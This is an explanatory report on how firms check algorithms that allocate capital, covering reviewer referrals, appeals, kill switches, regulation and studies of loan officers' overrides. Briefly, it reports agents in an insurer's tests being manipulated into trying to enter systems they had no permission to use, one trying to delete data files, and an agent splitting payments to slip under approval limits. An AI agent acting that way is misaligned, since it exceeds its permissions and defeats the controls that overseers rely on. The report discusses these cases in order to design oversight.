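# Human Review, Appeals and Automatic Halts for Algorithms That Allocate Capital

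## Automated capital allocation and three checks on it

Capital allocation means deciding who or what receives money, on what terms, and when to withdraw it. Loan officers, traders and fund managers once made most of these decisions. Algorithms now make many of them outright and influence many more. A firm that relies on such a system has three main checks on it: a person can review some of its decisions, the people and firms it turns down can appeal, and a rule can halt it when its results get worse. Which of these checks can work in a given market depends mostly on how fast the system decides and how long its mistakes take to show.

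### What the systems decide

Some consumer lenders now make loans with very little staff involvement. Upstart (2026), a US marketplace whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 425,356 loans in the first quarter of 2026, 91% of them fully automated. A personal loan counts as fully automated if nobody at the company had to step in between the first rate request and funding. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, the definition covers only the steps up to approval, because some places require human action before funding. The 91% covers only completed loans, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person reviewed.

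Square, Block's merchant-payments arm, lends to the shops whose card payments it processes. According to American Banker's *Square updates AI to expand and speed up merchant lending*, Square used to watch a new merchant's sales for a month or two before offering a loan. It can now set an amount from the merchant's first payment by comparing that sale with similar businesses in the area. Other lenders leave the decision to a person. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a regional bank where generative AI drafts a preliminary credit proposal for human approvers in 15 minutes instead of more than a day.

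A trading system's output is a price or an order. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, uses the example of a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to its clients. Language models turn news and analyst reports into signals. Other models forecast prices and trading costs, and another layer, trained by trial and error against a measured reward, adjusts the quotes as the market moves. Every trade must then pass checks outside the AI that enforce fixed limits on position, size and price. The practitioners behind the review know of no market-facing AI that runs with full autonomy today.

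Portfolio management means choosing how much of each asset to hold. Robo-advisers automate it for retail customers, from profiling the customer to rebalancing the holdings. Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* reports that staff at Norway's $2.2 trillion sovereign wealth fund receive daily AI risk assessments of the previous day's investments and can act on them immediately.

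Venture investors, who buy stakes in young private companies, get more pitches than they can read, so a tool that ranks pitches in effect determines which founders get a meeting. The Financial Stability Board reports a similar use in private equity, where some asset managers use AI to find more investment opportunities for their teams to consider.

Company exclusion is the decision not to hold a company at all, on grounds such as corruption or forced labour. The Norwegian fund owns stakes in about 7,200 companies. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that since 2025 the fund has used large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. A flag from that screening does not by itself exclude a company. A Council on Ethics evaluates cases and makes recommendations, which in 2025 covered two makers of key parts for nuclear weapons, among others, according to the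 Norwegian government's *Work under the various criteria*. *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline published in October 2026 by the anti-nuclear campaign group ICAN Norge, states that interim guidelines currently prevent any exclusion on ethical grounds.

### Scores, cut-offs and wrong decisions

Many of these systems use a score and a cut-off. The score ranks cases by their expected outcome, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, and the cut-off is the score at which the decision changes from yes to no. Block (2025) described one such system to its investors in unusually plain terms. The company computes a score for every customer of Cash App, its consumer payments app, and maps each score to an expected loss. A cut-off then separates customers who are good enough risks to lend to from those who are not. The stated goal is to maximise profit, and in a simulated downturn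 the scores fall and the best cut-off becomes stricter.

A lender can set a cut-off by comparing its expected gain and loss on a loan. Suppose it earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $7,000 when one defaults. If the borrower's probability of default is *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × $1,000 and the expected loss is *p* × $7,000. The two are equal at *p* = 1,000 / 8,000, or 12.5%, so the lender should refuse applicants above that level. It will therefore refuse an applicant with a 15% probability of default, even though that applicant has an 85% chance of repaying.

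A lender makes a wrongful approval when it lends to someone who then fails to repay, and a wrongful refusal when it turns down someone who would have repaid. As the 15% applicant shows, most refusals near the cut-off are wrongful. A stricter cut-off reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. The lender eventually sees its wrongful approvals in its accounts, but it never sees its wrongful refusals because it can observe repayment only on loans it granted, a gap statisticians call selective labels.

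Both terms depend on a decision's outcome, which is a harsh standard. One in 25 loans with a correctly estimated 4% risk of default still goes bad, and no reviewer could have known which one. A check can realistically catch only decisions that were wrong on the evidence available, for instance because the system mistook a monthly income for an annual one.

### An invented lender

Consider an invented lender that makes personal loans to two groups of applicants.

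| Each month | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Approvals | 4,880 (61%) | 1,120 (56%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Refusals | 3,120 | 880 | 4,000 |

The lender expects 4% of approved loans to default within 12 months, or 240 of the 6,000 it approves each month. Group B's approval ratio (its approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate) is 56/61, or 0.92. This is called the adverse impact ratio in US law. The lender can use it as a baseline to watch, but a ratio below 1 does not prove unfair treatment, since the groups may differ in income or existing debts.

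A model that was sound when the lender built it can become unreliable through drift, a change in applicants, markets or behaviour that makes its past performance a poor guide. Block, which was promoting its own credit score, noted that credit card delinquencies nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024 while the average traditional credit score hardly moved. A lender that kept the same cut-off on a traditional score through those years probably took on more risk.

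Drift can make a model less accurate or less fair, and one can happen without the other. If defaults at the invented lender rise from 4% to 6% in both groups while approvals stay the same, another 120 loans from each month's lending default. The approval ratio is still 0.92, so the model has become less accurate but, by this measure, no less fair. If defaults instead stay at 4% but approvals in group B drop from 56% to 45%, group B gets 900 loans a month instead of 1,120, and its approval ratio falls to 0.74. The lender's overall approval rate slips only from 60% to 57.8%, so a manager who watches losses and total volume would see almost nothing wrong.

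### Review, appeal and halt

In a review, a person examines an individual decision. Often the system hands the case over before the decision takes effect, which is called a referral. If the reviewer then departs from the model's recommendation, that is an override. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes human approval of every decision ("human-in-the-loop") from human intervention only periodically or when necessary ("human-on-the-loop"), for example when the model's confidence is low. It also says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, a condition that is hard to meet.

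Human review works well for individual bad decisions, such as those caused by a misread payslip or a shop's sales dipping because of roadworks outside, but it is poor at finding patterns. When group B's approval rate falls to 45%, the fault adds 220 refusals a month to the usual 880. Each extra refusal may look reasonable by itself, and a reviewer who reads one file at a time has nothing to compare it with.

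An appeal is a request by the affected person or firm to have a decision made again. Appeals are useful because applicants know things about their own circumstances that were never in the file. But people only contest decisions that go against them, so appeals can reveal wrongful refusals but almost never wrongful approvals. The 4,000 people the invented lender refuses each month might appeal, while the 240 borrowers who will default have no reason to.

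A halt takes the model out of live decisions and hands them to a fallback, such as an older model or a team of underwriters. A restriction is a partial stop, such as lower limits, fewer products or more referrals. The Financial Stability Board describes a similar range of responses to poor test results, including closer monitoring, confining a model to lower-risk uses and retiring it. A person can order a stop, as with the kill switches on trading systems, or a circuit breaker can impose one automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit.

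Halts are meant for a fault that repeats across so many cases that correcting decisions one by one would never catch up. The invented lender approves about 200 loans a day and expects borrowers to repay 192 of them. If the fallback cannot keep pace, a halt delays all 200, including the 192 that the lender expects borrowers to repay. A halt also does not help anyone the model has already refused or recover money the lender has already paid out.

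### Speed of decision and speed of feedback

A person can review a decision before it takes effect only if the decision can wait that long. Using outcomes to trigger a halt requires them to appear soon enough. The timings below are rough.

| Domain | Time to decide | Time until results show | Checks with the best chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer credit | Seconds to days | A year or more; weeks for very short loans | Review of selected cases, appeal, halt on early signs |
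| Small-business credit | Seconds to days | One to four months for short loans, nine months or more for others | Review of selected cases, appeal, halt on early signs |
| Trading | Fractions of a second | Seconds | Automatic limits and halts |
| Portfolio management | Days to months | Daily in prices, years for a reliable verdict | Review of large changes, restriction |
| Venture screening | Seconds to rank, weeks to invest | Several years | Review |
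| Company exclusion | A day to flag, months to decide | Years, or never | Review, appeal by the company |

Trading is at one extreme, because a dealer's quotes change too fast for anyone to review them in advance and there is no refused applicant to appeal. But a bad quote shows up as a loss almost at once, and a rule that tracks the running loss can stop the system within seconds. Fast feedback can also mislead. In another illustrative case from the Financial Markets Standards Board, self-adjusting agents set prices for corporate bonds, and one of them treats a price move caused by its own trades as a market signal. It then trades more aggressively, which pushes the price further. This is a good reason to keep the limits outside the learning system.

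In credit, the problem is the delay before a lender learns how its loans turned out. Its exposure is roughly the number of loans it makes each month multiplied by that delay in months. With the fault that raises defaults from 4% to 6%, the invented lender will have approved 72,000 loans by the time the first day's loans have a full 12-month record, and 1,440 more of them will default than planned. If its loans ran for 21 days, the average that Block gives for Cash App's consumer loans, the same fault would have affected about 4,200 loans and caused 84 extra defaults before the first results came in.

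The 72,000 is a worst case, because borrowers in trouble start to miss payments well before the year is out, and lenders can use these early signs. The Financial Stability Board cites a bank whose models in 2022 identified over 95% of bad small-business loans at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying. That is encouraging, but a model could catch every bad loan by flagging every borrower, and the case study omits how many healthy borrowers the bank's models flagged.

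Final results can take much longer than a year. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly filing, lists personal loans, excluding small-dollar loans, made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024 and in the fourth quarter of 2024 as likely to miss the returns targeted when they were made. At the end of June 2026, the oldest of these loans were about three years old, and the shortfall was still a forecast.

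So a lender that wants to halt on falling accuracy has to act on substitutes for the final outcome. But it knows approval rates the same day, and a drop like group B's can trigger a warning within weeks. Review and appeal fit the pace of lending fairly well. Most borrowers can wait a day while someone reads a referred case, and a lender loses little by reversing a refusal a week later.

Lenders also have some choice over how long they wait to see whether a loan is repaid. Block presents its short loans as an advantage because its loan book turns over about 17 times a year and every new loan triggers a fresh credit decision. Square's loans to new and seasonal merchants run for 30 to 120 days, compared with its usual terms of nine months or more, which should have a similar effect. However, a short loan only tests whether someone can repay soon, and is weak evidence of how the same borrower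 would manage a three-year debt.

Portfolio managers see prices every day but are still slow to learn whether a strategy works, because a bad quarter is weak evidence that it has failed. Venture investors may wait several years for a company to be sold, go public or close, and a fund makes too few investments for an automatic halt based on results to be much use. But they can discover some of their wrongful refusals more easily than lenders can, because a start-up they turned down may later succeed publicly with someone else's money.

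Exclusion decisions get the least feedback. Evidence that a company used forced labour may surface years later or not at all, and the share price after the fund sells does not show whether it did. People have to judge the evidence case by case, and the company is often best placed to point out a mistake because it knows its suppliers and can afford lawyers.

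## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

Most lending decisions can wait a day for a person to review them, but reviewing them all takes a large staff. At the invented lender, a reviewer who handles 20 files a day for 20 working days covers 400 a month, so reviewing all 10,000 monthly applications would take 25 reviewers. The number it actually needs depends on which applications it wants them to read.

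| Files a person reads | Files a month | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every application | 10,000 | 25 |
| Every refusal | 4,000 | 10 |
| The fifth of applications the model is least sure about | 2,000 | 5 |
| A random sample of decisions | 400 | 1 |

A reviewer who handles twenty files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If the lender told five reviewers to sign off on all 10,000 applications, they would have less than five minutes per file, enough to check that a form is complete but not to question its contents. The workload also grows when the model goes wrong. The fall in group B's approvals described earlier would add 220 refusals a month, and ten reviewers who were just keeping up would fall further behind each month.

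### Approval of every action, or only of large ones

In the strictest approach, a person approves every action before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft is where the Board suggests this for cases in which accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. This approach also suits venture investments and large company loans, where decisions are few and each is worth days of someone's time.

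At high volume the usual failure is rubber-stamping, where the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends. The board suggests investigating people who consistently approve the recommendations of an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal) unchanged. This is a sensible place to start, although a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If a model is right about 96 files in 100, a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing will both approve nearly all of them. The firm has to find out what each reviewer did with the four files the model got wrong, and experiments suggest that reviewers often miss such errors.

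It is cheaper to refer only cases above a limit on size or risk, such as loans over $25,000. For agents that handle money, the board's draft suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person must make the transfer. A limit like this is easy to explain and audit, and it caps how much the firm can lose on any one unreviewed decision.

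A limit on each transaction doesn't catch small mistakes that add up. The drift described earlier, which raised defaults from 4% to 6%, could occur entirely in loans below the limit. An agent can also get round the limit without anyone intending it to, for example by splitting one large payment into several small ones because small ones go through faster. So a firm also needs a limit on the running total.

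### Referral when the model is unsure

The standard rule for referring uncertain cases comes from early work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed a machine that can either classify an item or reject it and leave it to someone else. The machine should reject an item when the expected penalty for misclassifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of *t*, the machine should reject any item whose most probable class has a probability below 1 − *t*. With *t* = 0.1, it classifies only items whose most probable class has a probability of at least 90%.

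In lending the two kinds of error have different costs. Take the earlier figures, where the lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $7,000 on a default. For an applicant with default probability *p*, the expected cost of error is:

- *p* × $7,000 if the model approves
- (1 − *p*) × $1,000 if the model refuses

The model chooses the option with the lower expected cost, so that figure is the expected cost of the model's error. It is highest at the 12.5% cut-off, where both options have an expected cost of $875.

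Suppose a review costs $35, counting the reviewer's time and the applicants who give up waiting. Suppose also that it removes one-twentieth of the expected cost of error, because reviewers can't foresee events such as job losses. A review is then worth $35 only when that expected cost is above $700, which means a default probability between 10% and 30%. If reviewers were always right, the range would be 0.5% to 96.5%, which covers nearly everyone. If more than 2,000 applicants a month fall between 10% and 30%, too many for the lender's five reviewers, the lender can raise the $700 threshold. At $800, the range narrows to between 11.4% and 20%.

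So a decision is uncertain when the applicant's chance of default is close to 12.5%. Some software reports confidence as the distance from 50%, and a lender that used such a score for referrals would send its reviewers the wrong files. Refusing an applicant with a 50% chance of default is an easy decision, even though the outcome is uncertain, because 50% is far above 12.5%.

The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the model's own probabilities. If the system reads a monthly income as an annual one, it may give a good applicant a 45% chance of default and refuse them without referral. Drift causes the same problem on a larger scale, because the model keeps giving confident scores based on conditions that no longer hold. Lenders should therefore also refer cases based on signs that don't depend on the score, such as a stated income that conflicts with the applicant's bank transactions,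 or an application unlike any in the training data.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that a review has the same cost and the same value in every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption by also modelling how well the reviewer would do on each case. The system refers a case when the reviewer's expected loss from error, plus the cost of the review, is lower than the model's expected loss from error.

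Suppose the model wrongly decides 12% of applications from both salaried and self-employed people, while the reviewer wrongly decides 15% of the salaried applications and 8% of the self-employed ones. Chow's rule would treat the two groups the same because it considers only the model's chance of error. Learning to defer would refer only the self-employed applicants, because the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model on salaried ones.

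In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained a model together with the rule that refers cases to a reviewer, using data about criminal reoffending and hospital patients. The combined system was more accurate or fairer than one whose referral rule ignored the reviewer, even when the reviewer was biased or inconsistent. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a training method that, given enough data, correctly compares the model with the reviewer.

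Neither approach limited how many cases each person could take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) added such limits and assigned different costs to different errors. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, its method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives.

These results are promising, but Madras and colleagues and Alves and colleagues both used simulated reviewers. A real lender would need records of what its reviewers decided on all kinds of files, including ones it would not normally refer. Because of selective labels, it also could not tell whether the reviewers' refusals were right. And the model of the reviewer goes out of date when staff leave or the lender changes its instructions to reviewers. For most lenders, a plain referral band, plus a record of the types of file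 on which reviewers improve decisions, is probably the better place to start.

### When referral widens gaps between groups

Referring uncertain cases to a reviewer can help one group of applicants much more than another. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2020) let models abstain when unsure on five image and text datasets, then measured accuracy on the remaining cases. Average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell as models abstained more.

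Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions in each of two groups and gets 100 wrong in group A and 200 wrong in group B. The lender refers the 200 least certain cases from each group to a person, and these include 60 of the errors in each group. Among the 800 cases left to the model in each group, 40 are wrong in group A (5%) and 140 in group B (17.5%). Accuracy has improved for both groups, but the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to 12.5, because the model made most of its group B errors with high confidence and so they were not referred. Jones and colleagues found this pattern especially where a model had learned a shortcut that holds for most people but fails for a minority.

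None of the five datasets came from lending, and the study did not measure what happens to the cases passed to a person. Reviewers could narrow the gap if they handle group B's referrals well, or widen it if they make the same mistakes as the model.

Jones and colleagues found one remedy, which was to train models to be about equally accurate across groups from the start. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that abstention helps all groups if the score satisfies a condition called sufficiency. Roughly, a score must mean the same thing in every group, so applicants scored at 10% should default at the same rate in A and in B. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities*, instead adjusted a trained model so that its decisions met set limits on abstention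 and unequal treatment.

The lender can check Lee's condition only among the people it approved, because of selective labels, but it can count referrals by group immediately. If 700 of its 2,000 referrals come from group B, then 35% of group B's applicants wait for a person, compared with about 16% of group A's. The delay is a disadvantage even if every referral ends in the right decision.

### Second looks, samples and live supervision

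Reviewing refusals can catch good applicants the model turned down, a mistake that doesn't show up in a lender's accounts. At the invented lender, this takes ten reviewers and, at $35 a file, costs $140,000 a month. A refused applicant whose true default risk is 5% is worth an expected $600 to the lender (95% of $1,000, minus 5% of $7,000). The reviews therefore break even if they find about 233 such applicants a month, or one refusal in 17. Before hiring anyone, a lender could test on a few hundred files whether reviewers can reach that rate.

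When reviewers see only refused applications, the only change they can make is to approve a loan. The usual failure is that reviewers who want to look useful approve too many, and nobody checks for wrongful approvals. The lender should track repayment on the reversed cases separately from its other loans.

Sampling after the fact means reading a random selection of completed decisions. It comes too late to stop a bad loan, although the lender can still reopen a refusal. But the sample includes decisions the model made with high confidence, so it gives a fair estimate of the system's error rate. If reviewers find errors in 5% of 400 files, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%.

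Samples are bad at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one file in 200, a sample of 400 has about a 13% chance of missing it, and a sample of 100 has a 61% chance. Random samples also include too few files from small groups. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 80 files from group B, so a 5% error rate for that group would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. Taking 200 files from each group reduces that margin to three points.

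Sampling is the first job to give a reviewer, because every other review pattern relies on a rule about where the mistakes are, and a lender needs the sample to find out whether that rule is wrong. A lender with five reviewers could assign one to the sample and four to referrals, which would cut its referral capacity from 2,000 to 1,600.

The last pattern is a supervisor who watches a running system and can step in. One person can cover many decisions this way, but the supervision works only if that person notices a problem and acts in time. The hypothetical lender approves about 200 loans a day, so a supervisor who takes a day to diagnose a problem lets about 200 more through. An agent that sends one payment a second would send 86,400 in the same time. Trading firms therefore pair the supervisor with a kill switch and automatic limits.

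Supervisors may also hesitate because stopping a system can itself cause damage. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some worried that using a kill switch on one system could delay payments across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board's draft includes a milder option, in which people take over a system's work in stages. A supervisor is more likely to use a control like that early, while the evidence is still unclear.

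### What the EU and the Financial Stability Board ask of firms

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The Act also requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

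Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin for credit scoring on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, moves that date to 2 December 2027.

Under Article 14, human oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but a person need not approve each loan. A lender could therefore plausibly comply with a mix of referrals, sampling and a supervisor who can stop the model. That mix would fail if the reviewers lacked the time or real power to overrule the system. The high-risk category covers credit for individuals, but not loans to companies, trading systems or portfolio tools.

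The Financial Stability Board's guidance covers all of these areas but is voluntary. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 practices. The tenth, as listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), is human oversight in proportion to risk, complexity and autonomy. The board was firmer about agents than it had been in June. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it now calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

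A trigger based only on transaction value would miss some of the dangers the Financial Stability Board describes. DIGIT reports that in one of the board's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Deleting a file has no transaction value, so firms also need triggers based on the type of action. In its draft, the board had already suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the agent's original task. It also suggested setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For instance, the invented lender might double its referrals whenever the error rate in its monthly sample passes 7%.

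Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the board that the draft was clear but lacked specific, enforceable expectations. That description seems right, and the lack matters particularly for triggers, because a firm can set its approval limit so high that no agent ever reaches it and still say that it has one.

### Whether human review can keep up

Some financial firms doubt that case-by-case review will remain workable. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 saw the rise of AI agents as a challenge to the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. At the February meeting of the Bank's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, members expected human review to come under more strain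 as firms move agents from the back office into markets. By June, members were saying that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not be practical everywhere, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

These are the opinions of the consortium's members, who were speaking for themselves and not for their employers. Neither the roundtable summary nor the minutes give figures for how many cases reviewers handle or how many errors they miss. Firms also save money if regulators accept less review. But some regulators seem to be moving the same way. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think it is more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

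The proposed alternatives are of several kinds:

- **Testing before use.** Consortium members suggested wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unfamiliar data to see how its system responds.
- **Fixed limits on actions.** They also discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate a language model's reasoning from what the system can actually do.
- **Closer monitoring.** One member thought that errors may become so hard to spot that firms will have to watch a system's individual components in real time, and not only its outputs.
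- **Automatic stops.** For some high-risk uses, members suggested circuit breakers set in advance.
- **AI that helps with the monitoring.** The Financial Stability Board's draft says this may become warranted as firms put AI to more uses, with people responding to the alerts and the firm still accountable.

Using AI as a monitor reduces the number of decisions people must read, but the workload can still be large. If a system makes a million decisions a month and the monitor flags 2% of them, people still have 20,000 files to review, which is work for 50 reviewers. The monitor may also fail to flag the model's errors, especially if both use the same data. In February, Bank of England consortium members warned that shared dependencies can make systems fail together even when the underlying models differ.

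The firms are right that having people approve every action is impractical. If each reviewer can read 400 files a month, a million monthly decisions would take 2,500 reviewers. One person can still review a random sample of 400, and because precision depends almost entirely on sample size, the margin of error is about the same for a million decisions as for 10,000. But a sample that small will usually miss a rare disaster. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would touch 100 of a million monthly cases, and a sample of 400 would miss it 96% of the time. This is the best argument for using fixed limits and testing alongside review. Making someone accountable for a system doesn't replace review, because that person still needs a way to find out that the system is making mistakes.

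Most firms have yet to face this problem with agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full version, 80% had deployed agents, but only 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Some banks want to go further. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours by themselves. Its chief analytics officer said, however, that agents that run for longer were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

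The same survey gives a reason to be wary of replacing reviewers soon, since a firm without ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of its systems has little to put in a reviewer's place. While 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies or principles, DIGIT reports that only about half had ongoing monitoring and only about half carried out periodic reviews.

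## How well human review works in lending and investment

Human reviewers can improve on a model's decisions, but in the best available studies the gains are uneven and hard to measure. The gains come mostly when reviewers have information that the model lacks, or notice that the reasons given for its decision don't fit the case. There is much less evidence that reviewers prevent discriminatory decisions.

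### Following the model too much or too little

The same reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong recommendations, on one file and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its correct ones, on another.

Aversion to algorithms does more harm than it seems to, because a good model is right most of the time. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 120 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 100 of them at random will correct about 12 mistakes and create about 88 new ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, review helps only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right.

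A group of German bankers seems to have done slightly worse than the model they were reviewing. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. Their model predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk rating, and could earn €10 rewards for correct recommendations. Their final advice differed from the model's 30% of the time and was three percentage points less accurate. These figures imply that the bankers were right in about 45% of the cases where they disagreed with the model, which is better than disagreeing at random but below the 50% needed to match its accuracy.

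The three-point drop is not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of eight points to a gain of two. The bankers also saw only the risk rating, not the model's recommendation, so some of their departures from the recommendation may not have been deliberate. Still, the result makes a large improvement unlikely.

Automation bias may get worse as AI systems get better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so a stronger system can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, and Yang and colleagues summarise the result as poorer screening by recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much. Loan officers face a similar incentive, since someone who reads 20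 files and finds 19 in order will be tempted to skim the next 20.

### When the model discriminates

The largest experiment on whether reviewers catch discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and the recruiters chose whom to hire.

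The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done the tasks that decided the outcome. In the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. A banker's pay averaged €4.40 and depended on how much one of the borrowers they chose had repaid.

Some professionals worked alone. Others had either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a generic one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Participants still followed the generic model as readily as the fair one.

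Without a model, participants tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

However, participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic model influenced choices in the same direction every time, and a small effect on each decision doesn't cancel out over thousands of decisions, so reviewers who mostly ignore a biased model can still pass on its bias.

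Participants' preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model or no model. This supports a weaker claim than the paper makes when it also concludes that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

Choosing between two strangers in a repayment game is very different from reviewing a real credit file. The "fair" model was fair only in that it excluded two inputs, and income or education could partly act as proxies for them. The stakes were tiny, and participants didn't have to answer to a manager or a regulator. But the experiment was easier than real review in one respect, because real reviewers rarely get an explicit warning that their model discriminates.

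### Overrides prompted by the model's reasons

The algorithm's reasons were more useful in a field experiment on real loan applications. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators work with an algorithm under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, but the size of the improvement varied across the conditions.

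Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that the gains came from the few files where an evaluator corrected its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but they chose better when to disagree. They refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in bad approvals.

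The useful signal was what the paper calls self-contradiction, where the algorithm's reasons conflict with each other or with the facts of the case. At the invented lender, a refusal might list low debts and ten years in the same job as its main reasons. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often in such cases, and they were more likely to be right. Other differences between how people and the algorithm decided also led to disagreement but added no value, and too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

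Neither the paper's abstract nor Lu's interview quantifies these gains, so they don't show whether the extra good loans would pay for the evaluators' time. In the Joint Research Centre's study, by contrast, participants saw reasons for every grade and still passed on the model's bias. The results may differ because a contradiction looks like a mistake, whereas a minus sign beside "female" is consistent with everything else the model does.

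### Loan officers with the final say

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, provides an unusually detailed record of overrides. It relied on loan officers until 2020 and then on an AI system alone. In mid-2023 it returned the final decision to officers, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped the system from charging risky borrowers more. The system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

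*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. It compared each loan's actual profit with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the AI's terms.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
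| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The officers' decisions earned ¥1,044 more per loan on average and beat the estimate on 57% of the loans. After the researchers trimmed the extremes, the results of the overrides ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount borrowed to a gain of 11.4%, so the worst overrides lost more than the best ones gained.

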